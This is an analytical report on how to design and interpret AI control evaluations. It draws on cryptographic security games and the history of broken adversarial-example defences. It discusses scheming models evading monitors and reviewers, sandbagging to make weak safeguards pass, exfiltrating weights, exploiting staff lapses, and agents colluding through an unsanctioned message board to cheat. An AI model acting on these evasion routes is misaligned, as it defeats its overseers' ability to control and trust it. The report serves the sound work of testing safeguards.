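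Limits on the red team's hours, money and number of attempts restrict only the testers, so the developer wants the red team to have at least as much of each as the real adversary. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies this to human novices who try to get dangerous help from an AI assistant. Its red team may combine parts of the output from any number of conversations and submit answers as often as it likes, within a reasonable rate limit. It learns its score each time and can look for the easiest requests to do first. It also has at least as much information about the safeguards as a real novice would. If somebody posts a working attack online, the red team should be able to find it as quickly as a novice could.

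If the list lets the red team do everything the real adversary can do, and the red team is skilled enough to use those powers, a pass is more informative than a failure. A failure may only mean that the red team used an advantage the real adversary will never have. This is the opposite of a norm-bounded test, where a failure is more informative.

This generosity toward the red team must have a limit. The most cautious policy would be to never build or deploy a very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned. Redwood Research describes the control approach as strictly less cautious than that, but prefers it because it seems more achievable in the political conditions Redwood expects.

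### A closer precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers have long defined security by listing what an adversary may do. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes the usual form, a game between an adversary and a "challenger" who plays the honest side. A scheme is secure if, for every efficient adversary, the probability of a particular event is very close to a target such as one half. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, a number such as the key length.

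One of these games defines semantic security for public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it:

1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it, and hands over the result.
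4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

Random guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's advantage is the distance between its success rate and one half. The scheme is semantically secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial as the security parameter grows.

ElGamal encryption satisfies this definition under a standard assumption. A toy version multiplies whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The secret key is 6, and the public key is 18, the remainder of 2^6 = 64. To encrypt the message 3, the sender picks a random exponent, say 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. The sender then raises the public key to the same exponent to get the mask, 18^4, which leaves a remainder of 4. Multiplying the message by the mask gives 12, so the sender transmits the pair (16, 12). The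 receiver raises 16 to the secret power 6, gets the same mask, and divides 12 by it to recover 3. Real keys are so long that nobody knows a practical way to find the mask from the public numbers.

In the game above, the adversary can't request decryptions. Suppose it can now request the decryption of any pair except the one it was given. It can double the second number, which turns 12 into 24, or 1 modulo 23, and request the decryption of (16, 1). The answer is 6, and half of that is the secret message. Adding this one power to the adversary's list breaks a scheme that was secure without it.

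Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, compared three such lists. The adversary gets no decryptions, gets them only before it receives the challenge (the encrypted message it has to attack), or gets them both before and after. They combined each list with two goals, learning something about the message and turning the encrypted message into a different one with a related meaning, such as a number that is larger by one. This gave six definitions of security. A scheme that keeps messages secret under the longest list also meets the other five definitions. But secrecy against an adversary that gets only early decryptions does not imply resistance to tampering by an adversary that gets none, or vice versa.

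Ranking becomes harder when the number of requests is limited. In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Phan and Pointcheval (2004) considered adversaries who may request a limited number of decryptions before the challenge and a limited number after it. They proved that for any m and n there is a scheme that an adversary can break with m + 1 early requests and n + 1 late ones, but cannot break with only m early requests, however many late ones it makes, or with only n late requests, however many early ones it makes. The proof assumes that schemes exist that are secure under the longest list.

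The budgets (2, 5) and (5, 2) both allow seven requests, but neither is stronger than the other. With m = 2 and n = 1, the theorem gives a scheme that withstands (2, 5) but not (5, 2), and with m = 1 and n = 2 it gives a scheme for which the reverse is true. A red team's hours, attempts and information are less alike than two kinds of decryption request, so there is even less reason to expect a single scale for them.

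Cryptographers can at least aim for the longest list of adversary powers. Bellare and colleagues admit that this list looks artificial, because it lets the adversary decrypt everything except the one message it cares about. They defend it because schemes that withstand such an adversary are safer to build into larger systems. They also cite Daniel Bleichenbacher's discovery that a popular encryption standard failed against an adversary who could request decryptions, and that this failure caused problems in a popular protocol. Control evaluations have no obvious longest list, except one that lets the red team switch the safeguards off.

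### What the adversary may know

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to attacks on machine learning models. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an adversary can't work it out by using the system. Fresh random numbers for each input can meet both conditions, but a fixed random number that the system adds to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing an output with what it should have been, and then subtract it.

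Redwood Research's rule about inputs fits this principle well. The red team knows what kind of tasks to expect but not which ones it will get, just as an attacker may know how a cipher picks its random numbers but not which numbers it picked. Similarly, if a safeguard picks tasks at random for human review, the red team should know how often reviews happen but not which tasks will be reviewed.

Balesni and colleagues, however, recommend keeping the details of the safeguards secret from the model and preventing copies of the model from sharing what they learn. These secrets don't meet either of Carlini and colleagues' conditions well, because a developer can't replace the design of its safeguards as quickly as a key, and a model that works under them for months may learn a lot about them. Balesni and colleagues also suggest that the red team could have access to the company's security protocols,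 which they count as an advantage over the real model. A developer can follow both recommendations by running the test as though the model knew the secrets, then trying to keep them anyway. Secrecy then adds a margin of safety that the test result doesn't rely on.

### A proof that covers every adversary

Shoup proves the semantic security of ElGamal by comparing the real game with an altered one, in which the challenger replaces the mask with a random number of the same kind. In the altered game, the encrypted message gives no information about which message the challenger chose, so every adversary wins exactly half the time. Shoup then has to show that an efficient adversary cannot do noticeably better in the real game.

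Suppose some adversary wins the real game 60% of the time. We could use it to tell real masks from random ones. Given the public numbers and a mask of unknown origin, we run the game with that mask and answer "real" whenever the adversary wins. We would answer "real" 60% of the time when the mask is real and 50% of the time when it is random. But cryptographers assume that, for any efficient method, these two rates differ by at most a negligible amount. If this assumption, called the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, is true, no such adversary exists. The argument doesn't depend on how the adversary works, so it also covers methods that nobody has thought of.

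A control evaluation offers no comparable guarantee. The red team tries some of the strategies in S(k), and its best result is a lower bound on R(P, k), apart from sampling error. Schwinn and colleagues note that certificates also provide an upper bound for image classifiers. No such bound is available for safeguards that consist of language models and human reviewers. Nobody has a mathematical description of what a reviewer will notice, so nobody can show that deceiving the reviewer would require solving a problem believed to be hard.

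Cryptographic proofs are limited too, because they depend on assumptions like the one about masks and apply only to the scheme on paper. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that a single programming error can make the most secure system completely insecure, and that no amount of unit testing (running parts of a program on chosen inputs) will uncover a security vulnerability. Cryptographers would therefore consider a developer who relies on tests alone to be in a weak position.

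For a few harms, a developer could bound the threat without searching for the worst case. Suppose that a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes even with the best possible compression, and that the only connection out of the building carries at most one gigabyte a day. Sending all the weights over that connection would take at least 500 days, however capable the model is, so a 90-day deployment would be safe from this harm. The red team could then concentrate on whether the weights could get out another way and whether the model could raise the connection's limit. If the harm is subtly flawed research, the developer has no comparable quantity to measure and would still have to search for the worst case.

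## What must be assumed for a passed test to count as evidence of safety?

Suppose a red team searches until its budget runs out, and its best strategy causes the named harm in 1% of runs. That figure measures only what one red team achieved in one set of trials. The developer needs several assumptions to conclude from it that the deployed model, if it were scheming, would cause unacceptable harm at most about 1% of the time. A mistake about some of these assumptions could make the real risk many times higher.

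### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. The red team's best strategy works at least as well against the safeguards as anything the model would do.
2. The red team's powers include every power the model will have.
3. The parts of the system that the developer treats as trustworthy really are trustworthy.
4. The developer's list of harms is complete.

If the test is also representative of the real deployment, it follows that

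P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if the model schemes) ≤ measured risk + sampling error

If the first two premises hold, the model has no better strategy than the one the red team used. If the third also holds and the test is representative, this strategy would work about as often in deployment as it did in the test. The fourth lets the developer extend the conclusion from the harms the red team attempted to unacceptable outcomes in general.

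Strictly speaking, the first premise makes the second redundant. The red team only has to find an attack that is as likely to work as the model's, so a team that lacked one of the model's powers might still match it with a different attack. But nobody could be sure of that without testing the missing power, so in practice a developer has to defend both premises.

Balesni and colleagues work through a longer version of the argument for an imaginary agent that prepares training data for other models. With invented numbers, they put the chance of a successful attack at about 0.75%. Automated checks miss 1% of attacks, human reviewers miss 0.5% of the attacks that the checks flag, and half of the attacks that get through fail because of the agent's own mistakes:

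(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) × 0.5 ≈ 0.0075

If the agent held back during the test and really makes no mistakes, the risk doubles to 1.5%. If the reviewers were unusually alert because they knew about the test, but miss 5% of flagged attacks in ordinary use, the risk is about 3%. If both are true, it is about 6%, or eight times the figure in the safety case.

### Which way each mistake pushes the estimate

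A premise can be wrong in either direction.

| Premise | Mistake that makes the estimate too low | Mistake that makes the estimate too high |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's skill | The model finds a better attack | The red team finds an attack that the model never would |
| Red team's powers | The model has a power that the list leaves out | The list includes a power that the model lacks |
| Trusted parts | A trusted part is scheming or careless | The red team controls a part that would have been honest |
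| List of harms | The model causes a harm that nobody listed | The test counts outcomes that would do no real damage |

In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a test counts as conservative only if the first premise holds. That premise covers skill at both planning an attack and carrying it out, and Redwood Research treats the two differently. The red team gets every advantage in planning, but the model has to produce the harmful actions itself, on inputs the red team hasn't seen. In the original AI control experiments, the red team's model sometimes produced an attack that got past every safeguard. A strict worst-case analysis would have judged the safeguards worthless, because the model could produce a catastrophic output and might have done so every time. The researchers instead measured how often the model managed to produce one.

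Redwood Research describes this as the one place where its method isn't conservative. If the model can hide its ability, the measured rate will be too low. Testers can reduce that risk by training the model to carry out the attack, but the training may teach it something it couldn't do before, which would make the rate too high. To guard against this, they need a large variety of tasks, so the model can't just memorise a few tricks, and must keep the training tasks separate from the test tasks.

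A control evaluation errs on the safe side when it gives the red team knowledge or abilities that the real model lacks. Redwood Research assumes, among other things, that the model knows exactly which safeguards are in use, coordinates perfectly with all its copies, and can attack at a precisely chosen rate such as 0.01%. If the real model can do none of this, the test overstates the risk. But if the developer overlooks an ability the model has, the test understates the risk. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. A developer who assumed that the agents were isolated would have missed this ability.

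If part of the system is wrongly trusted, the risk estimate will be too low, perhaps far too low, because the red team has not attacked that part and other safeguards may depend on it. Redwood Research says that, without a research breakthrough, the only way it knows to rule out scheming confidently is to show that a model isn't capable enough to scheme. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* reports that developers often have one copy of a possibly misaligned model review another copy's work, and that nobody yet has a way to establish trust in the reviewer. A cautious developer can let the red team control the reviewing model too, as Balesni and colleagues do in one round of their example. Developers must also assume that employees follow the agreed procedure. Soto mentions that some may skip part of it out of laziness or malice, and expects a misaligned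 model to notice such lapses quickly and exploit them.

Developers can only list the harms they think of, and Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring the list is complete. Even with a complete list, the overall risk isn't necessarily acceptable when the risk from each threat is, as they claim in their example safety case, because the risks can add up. If each of the seven scenarios they list elsewhere in the paper had a 0.75% chance of ending in disaster, and the model could attempt all of them, the total could be as high as 5.25%. It would stay at 0.75% only if the model had to pick one scenario, for instance because any attempt would end the deployment.

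We must also make an assumption about what the developer would do after an alarm. Redwood Research recommends that control evaluations count catching the model as a success for the safeguards, arguing that clear evidence of misalignment would make a shutdown much more likely. Balesni and colleagues assume that the developer would shut the agent down immediately and examine all the data it had produced. If the developer instead fixed the immediate problem and carried on, the model might get many more attempts, and the test would have understated the risk.

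### Can a whole test be conservative?

Giving the red team generous powers in a control evaluation offsets an optimistic assumption elsewhere only if it affects the result at least as much. People often call an evaluation conservative because its red team has such powers, but we can't tell from that label whether their effect is large enough.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a red team with full knowledge of the safeguards succeeds 2% of the time. The real model knows less and would succeed only 0.5% of the time, so giving the red team full knowledge overstates the risk fourfold. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a trusted reviewing model is scheming, in which case the attack would succeed 60% of the time. The real risk is then 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 3.5%, well above the measured 2%. The test would overstate the overall risk only if the chance of misplaced trust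 were below about 2.5%. A developer who can't estimate that chance can't tell whether the test overstates or understates the risk.

In 2024, Redwood Research allowed for this sort of failure in a method it was itself recommending. If a control evaluation gave a chance of catastrophe below 1%, Redwood said it would put the real chance, assuming that the model is scheming, at something more like 5% to 20%. If, for illustration, the risk is 1% when the evaluation is sound and 50% when it is flawed, an overall risk of 5% implies about an 8% chance that the evaluation is flawed, and 20% implies about a 39% chance. Redwood still thought such evaluations were worth running, since they could reduce a much larger risk.

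In the third round of their example, Balesni and colleagues deliberately mix conservative and less conservative assumptions. The safeguards include a detector that reads the agent's internal activity. The red team is allowed to train the agent to attack, but not to train it against the detector, because full control over the agent's internals would probably make the test impossible to pass, even for safeguards that work. The developer relies on separate experiments to show that the detector will work on a real schemer. This may be a sensible compromise, but the 0.75% figure then depends on evidence from outside the control evaluation, and Balesni and colleagues note that nobody has yet validated such detectors in the way they describe.

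It is therefore more accurate to call individual assumptions conservative than to call a whole test conservative. Assuming that the red team knew the safeguards is conservative, but the same test may also depend on the assumption that the reviewing model is honest, which is not conservative however much the red team knew.

### Why a pass and a failure swap places

Carlini and colleagues put more weight on failing a norm-bounded test than on passing one. Redwood Research argues almost the reverse about control evaluations, reasoning that safeguards which work against a model with every assumed advantage would also work against a model that lacked some of them. Neither source compares the two fields, so the contrast is this report's inference.

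In a norm-bounded test, most of the permitted attacks are usually also open to the real adversary, so a failure normally carries over to the real system. A control evaluation is meant to permit every attack open to the real adversary. If it does, safeguards that withstand all the permitted attacks are safe from that adversary, but a failure may come from an attack that the adversary could never carry out.

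However, the more informative result is much harder to obtain in a control evaluation. Robustness researchers can establish that result with a single altered image, while control researchers have to argue that a search was good enough, an argument that again involves the first premise.

Testers can learn from a failed control evaluation by checking which powers the winning strategy needed. If it used only ordinary permissions that the model will also have, the test has found a real weakness in the safeguards. If it depended on reading the safeguards' source code, testers can remove that access and run the test again.

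In many real tests, neither set will contain the other. A red team might know more about the safeguards than the model does but have only a few weeks to work, while copies of the model operate for a year. Neither inference is then strictly valid, and the developer has to judge whether the red team's extra knowledge makes up for having less time.

### Could the red team be the stronger side?

Balesni and colleagues give four reasons to think that a red team can currently do better than the model:

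- It can learn from failed attacks, while a model that fails will usually get caught.
- It can use information that the model lacks, such as the company's security protocols.
- It can use tools that the model lacks, such as a search engine.
- It can get help from weaker AI systems that the developer trusts.

Redwood Research adds that the red team has more time to think than the model, because people can discuss a plan for weeks. If the developer monitors the model's written reasoning, the model may have to work out its plan in a single forward pass, the computation that produces the next piece of text.

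These are good reasons, but most of them depend on how the developer runs the deployment. The first holds only if someone notices failed attempts, and Balesni and colleagues concede that under some safeguards a model could make many quiet attempts before anyone noticed. The second is weaker if the model's training data included news reports and research papers about the company's safety measures, or internal documents added to make the model more useful. Redwood Research expects models to know a lot about the organisations where they work, much as employees do. Access to a search engine gives no advantage over an agent that can also use one.

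The argument about thinking time is less clear. Redwood Research suggests that a very clever person who knows mathematics and game theory could often take less than an hour to find a nearly optimal strategy against the safeguards they expect. If so, a model wouldn't need weeks of hidden reasoning to catch up with the red team. But the first premise only requires the red team to do as well as the model. If the best strategies are easy to find, a competent red team will find them too, and the model can't do much better. The red team's extra time matters most when good strategies are hard to find, which is also when it is harder to be confident that the red team has found one.

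Red teams also need a reason to try hard. Finding a flaw can delay a release, and red teamers whose employer wants to release the model may not look for flaws as thoroughly as a scheming model would. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying the red team more for finding larger flaws, not giving its members stock options in the developer, and bringing in government institutes or other outside experts. They consider the incentives an open problem. Weak incentives make the estimate of risk too low, and giving the red team many powers doesn't correct this if the team doesn't use them.

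Balesni and colleagues say they know of no reliable way to show that the red team is more capable than the model. They also say it is unclear whether this could be true for sufficiently capable AI systems. The argument's most important premise therefore rests on comparing the red team's advantages and disadvantages relative to the model, unless someone finds a way to measure the red team's strength.

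### Models more capable than their testers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent this: a party game with a hidden traitor, a debate in front of a judge, a code review for planted flaws, and a role-played escape from an AI company. They rated the players with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

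They then used the fitted scores to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed oversight in several steps, in which each successfully overseen model then oversees a stronger one, and used the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Party game | 13.5% |
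| Code review | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. Engels and colleagues also found that the rates generally fall as the gap grows. The games are much simpler than real deployments, and the researchers told the models to behave badly instead of training them to. In the escape game, another language model decided what happened, and planning an escape in a story is quite different from carrying one out.

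These results are mostly about the strength of safeguards, which is a different problem from the strength of the red team. A good red team will beat safeguards that are too weak for the model, so the developer will find out about them, but if the red team itself is too weak, the safeguards will pass and nothing in the result will reveal why.

The fitted scores suggest that a weak red team would matter most on tasks where general ability helps the attacker. Players with more general ability were much better at evading oversight in the code game, but hardly any better in the debate and the escape game. Suppose a red team is 400 points below the model in general ability and measures a risk of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If general ability doesn't help the attacker, the model's risk is also 1%. If skill at attacking rises point for point with general ability, the model's odds are 10 to 99, a risk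 of about 9%. A developer would therefore want to know how quickly skill at attacking rises with general ability on the task, as well as how large the gap is.

Part of this gap may disappear because the red team builds its adversary from the model itself. In the code game, more capable attackers did better because they more often managed to plant a working flaw. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. A red team that trains the model properly would have this kind of advantage, but it would not have any better plan that the model had thought of and withheld.

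Other evidence on attackers is mixed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that, across more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models, attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. It suggests that human red teams may become ineffective against future models. In those experiments the target was the model itself, whereas a control red team attacks the safeguards, so the drop doesn't directly apply to control evaluations. But more capable models were also better attackers, which is a reason to worry about a model that is more capable than its red team.

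Testers can be better than humans, however. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a trained AI red team that substantially outperformed human red-teamers on one dataset. AISI has also begun to automate its searches, partly because a monitor that stops AISI's staff might not stop a more skilled agent.

A stronger AI helper may be scheming too, in which case it could withhold its best ideas and make the red team look weaker than it is. Balesni and colleagues propose using helpers weak enough to trust, but these are also less likely to match the model under test. A developer who wants a more capable red team may therefore have to rely more on trust. Training a helper against a clear measure of success should limit how much it can hold back, at least where testers can tell whether an attack worked.

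### What conservatism costs

One drawback of giving the red team advantages that the model lacks is that a developer may reject safeguards that would have been good enough. Soto gives the example of a capability that the model certainly lacks, even allowing for sandbagging, but that a red team could teach it. If the rules permit this, the safeguards have to withstand a more capable model than the one being deployed. AISI's automated search has a similar advantage, since it learns from the monitor's feedback in ways that a deployed agent couldn't.

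Conservative tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong safeguards. Redwood Research thinks some of the most cost-effective safeguards depend on the model having a weakness that the tests assume it lacks. For example, having one copy of a model review another may work very well if the copies can't secretly cooperate, but a test that assumes perfect cooperation will show little benefit from it.

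Suppose that a developer can afford only one of two safeguards, and that a scheming model might be either clumsy or expert. These risks are invented:

| | Risk from a clumsy schemer | Risk from an expert schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 1% | 20% |
| Safeguard B | 8% | 15% |

A conservative test measures only the second column and favours B. If 80% of schemers would be clumsy, the average risk is 4.8% with A and 9.4% with B, so choosing B nearly doubles the expected harm. A is better whenever more than about 42% of schemers would be clumsy. The conservative test gives a valid upper limit on the risk with each safeguard, but it is a poor guide to choosing between them.

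Redwood Research thinks that the first misaligned models able to cause a catastrophe may well be too clumsy or inconsistent to do everything its conservative assumptions allow for. It doesn't think that most of the risk comes from situations in which all those assumptions hold. In one of its projects, for example, researchers needed a complicated numerical method and specialised chips to find the model's best rate of attack, and Redwood Research thinks it absurd that an AI could do the same calculation internally.

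But the paper gives reasons for making these assumptions anyway. They could all be true, or nearly true, of models that safeguards can still control. Developers who train away the scheming they can see may also be left mainly with competent schemers, because the incompetent ones get caught. The alternative assumptions are hard to test. For instance, testers could find out whether a model can attack at a rate of 0.01% only by training it to do so. Such a simple behaviour is easy to teach, so they would learn little about what the model could do before the training. Assuming that the model picks the best available strategy is at least a clear rule, and it leaves developers less room to choose whichever weak experiment makes their model look safe.

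Clear rules would be most valuable if regulators or companies insisted on convincing evidence of safety. Redwood Research has become less optimistic that they will. If AI surpasses human abilities within five years of Redwood's 2025 post, Redwood thinks it more likely than not that no leading company will follow a plan clearly shown to keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. It now thinks about half of AI control research should make the conservative assumptions, and it would add some credit, case by case, for safeguards that those assumptions undervalue.

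That division seems reasonable for research, and developers could likewise use less conservative tests to choose between safeguards. Using such a test to show that a deployment is safe is harder to justify, because the developer would need evidence that the model really is clumsy, and a competent schemer would have a strong reason to appear clumsy.

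## How can one tell whether the red team was strong enough?

A red team can fail because the safeguards were strong or because the red team was weak, and the score is the same in either case. Applying the test result to deployment assumes that the red team does at least as well as the model would. Researchers who study image classifiers make the same assumption about their attacks. They know how often that assumption was false because they have also attacked one another's published defences.

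### The record of broken defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Six were much weaker than people had believed, even against an attack that ignored them. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack specifically for each method, called an adaptive attack, and all ten methods failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger.

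A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Each paper claimed that its defence could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none gave a mathematical guarantee. They broke six of the defences completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The other two both trained the model on adversarial examples. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other kept only 15% accuracy under attack.

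The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, almost all of which had survived an adaptive attack by their own creators.

| Re-test | Defences tested | Defences broken |
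|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |

That makes 30 out of 32 defences. There is little reason to suspect the attackers of choosing easy targets. Carlini and Wagner used the first seven papers that proposed detectors, and Athalye and colleagues used every paper at the conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate a variety of ideas and did not drop any after seeing the results.

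The 2020 result is the most worrying for control evaluations, because the defences' creators knew what a good test required and had tried to run one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AI systems may now be able to do some of this work, but the attack still has to be tailored to the defence.

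The problem also persisted after these three papers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper on newer systems that handle both images and text, finds that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

### How a weak attack can look like a strong defence

All seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had the same kind of flaw, called gradient masking. Most attacks on image classifiers search for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, so the search gets stuck even though the adversarial examples still exist.

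The linear classifier with weights (0.5, −1.5, 2) and a constant of zero shows how this happens. For inputs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.2 − 0.9 + 1.0 = 0.3. An attacker who may change each input by up to 0.1 can move them to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, which lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the label.

A "defence" could now round every input to the nearest tenth before classifying it. A tiny change to any input disappears in the rounding, so the score doesn't move and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore has no direction to follow and finds nothing. But the inputs 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 are already multiples of 0.1, so the old attack works exactly as before. Even an attacker who picked permitted changes at random would flip the label about once in every 21 tries.

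Rounding is one of several ways a defence can mask the gradient. Some defences add randomness, which changes the gradient each time the attacker computes it. Others pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the masking results from the defence's design, whether or not its creators intended it.

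Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test may be bad. Random guessing might find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, as in the rounding example. An attack that takes one step might beat an attack that takes many, or a looser limit on the size of the change might not make the attack more successful. They warn that checking for these signs may not catch every case of masking.

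### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more active check. They plant a weakness in the defended model and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer, so that anything in the defence that might obstruct an attack stays in place.
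2. Make many altered copies of the image. Some have changes well within the permitted limit, and others have changes exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the slightly altered copies, and a different label to the copies at the limit. Continue only if it separates them perfectly. Every copy at the limit is then an adversarial example, because it is a permitted change that flips the label.
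4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image, and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, and record whether any of them succeeds.

An attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds. If it scores below 95%, it fails the test, and we can't conclude anything from its failure to break the real defence. If the random tries succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy for a pass to mean much. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that rate, or if the random tries do about as well by the time it does, the attack has failed.

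They applied this to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The remaining two had not been broken, so they were a real test of the method. In the first case, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, which led them to a bug in the evaluation code. With the bug fixed and a longer search, the attack found the weakness 100% of the time, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60% to 1%. In the second case, the attack had ignored part of the defence, and a better attack cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

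The test missed two bad evaluations. In one, the attack was sound but had the wrong goal. It was designed to change whatever label the model had given, so it sometimes corrected labels that were wrong. The modified network never makes mistakes on unaltered images, so this flaw could not show up. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was probably too easy.

All thirteen evaluations were bad, so a test that rejected everything would have caught them all. It therefore also matters how the method treats good attacks. Nine of the thirteen improved attacks that did break these defences passed the test, and four failed. Those four were strong enough to do serious damage but probably not the strongest possible. Failing the test shows that the search for attacks was weak, but doesn't show whether the defence is weak. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for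 a convincing evaluation.

### The same attack with different code

Even choosing a well-known attack doesn't guarantee a strong search. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each the same budget of queries to the model. It scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined. With one type of limit, an attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its creators' code and 26% with a version from a popular software library. The library's version restarted its search five times by default, which used up the budget too early.

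The original code isn't always the better choice. On ImageNet, with a different type of limit, the creators' version of the same attack scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%, apparently because the two used different loss functions. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed something that another found. A score of 100% would only have meant matching the best known result, because nobody knew the true worst case.

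*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of this work, warns that someone could certify a model as robust using a poor version of an attack and leave its users exposed to a better one. A statement that a defence withstood a named attack is therefore incomplete without the attack's code and settings. A control evaluation is likewise incomplete if it reports what its red team was allowed to do but not how well the team used those permissions.

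### What carries over to control evaluations

The counts show that skilled people can search carefully, find nothing, and be wrong, and that reviewers at good conferences often don't notice. They don't imply that 30 out of 32 control evaluations are mistaken, because the people who built image defences mostly tested their own work, whereas a control evaluation has a separate red team whose job is to win.

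Gradient masking doesn't affect red teams, but their searches can still get stuck for reasons that have little to do with the safeguards, which makes the score more reassuring than it should be. The team may run out of time, its model may refuse to act as the attacker, or a bug in the test environment may block an attack that would work in the real one.

Testing the red team on a planted weakness would reveal many such failures. Someone outside both teams, such as the "green team" that Soto proposes, could weaken a copy of the safeguards and confirm that the named harm is now possible. The red team would then attack the copy without being told what had changed. If it found nothing, its failure to break the real safeguards would be poor evidence that they work.

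By planting several flaws, the developer could also roughly estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the red team finds eight of ten planted flaws and four real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about 80% of them, so there were about five and about one is left. If real flaws are harder to find, more are left.

This is harder to do well than with images. Zimmermann and colleagues could adjust the difficulty of their test and compare the attack with random attempts. An AI agent acting at random would almost never cause a specific harm, so any red team would look good by that comparison. A comparison with a red team that had very little preparation might be more useful. The people planting the flaws would also know roughly what red teams look for, which probably makes those flaws easier to find than average.

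### When the attacker is the model under test

In a control evaluation, the model under suspicion usually has to carry out the attack, even if the red team writes the plan. Sandbagging can therefore weaken the attack without the team knowing why. Image research avoids this problem because the attack is a separate program that doesn't sandbag.

The red team tells the model to attack, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have chosen to, but it does depend on how hard the model tries. This makes the measurement least reliable for scheming models, which may have a reason to hold back. Suppose a scheming model would succeed in 20% of attempts if it did its best. If it wanted its developer to adopt weak safeguards, it could follow the instruction but attack clumsily and succeed in 1%. The developer would record a risk of 1%, and the model could return to 20% in deployment. A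 harmless model might also hold back, because its safety training makes it reluctant to do damage, but then the low score would do less harm.

Training seems to recover hidden ability quite well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability remained. Another team, which didn't know the password, had to work out which models had hidden abilities.

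Changing the prompt did not reliably bring the ability back. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which made it hard to tell them from the sandbagging models. Even when the second team could train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly. A control red team has less need to make this distinction, because it wants the strongest attacker it can get, regardless of why a model scored low earlier.

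However, the example has to come from a task where the models were holding back, because training on other tasks did little to restore their performance. A control red team would therefore need at least one demonstration of a successful attack of the relevant kind, and it may not have one if the safeguards are good or the task is beyond human ability. It could get demonstrations by attacking a weakened copy of the safeguards, though these might not teach the model how to defeat the real ones.

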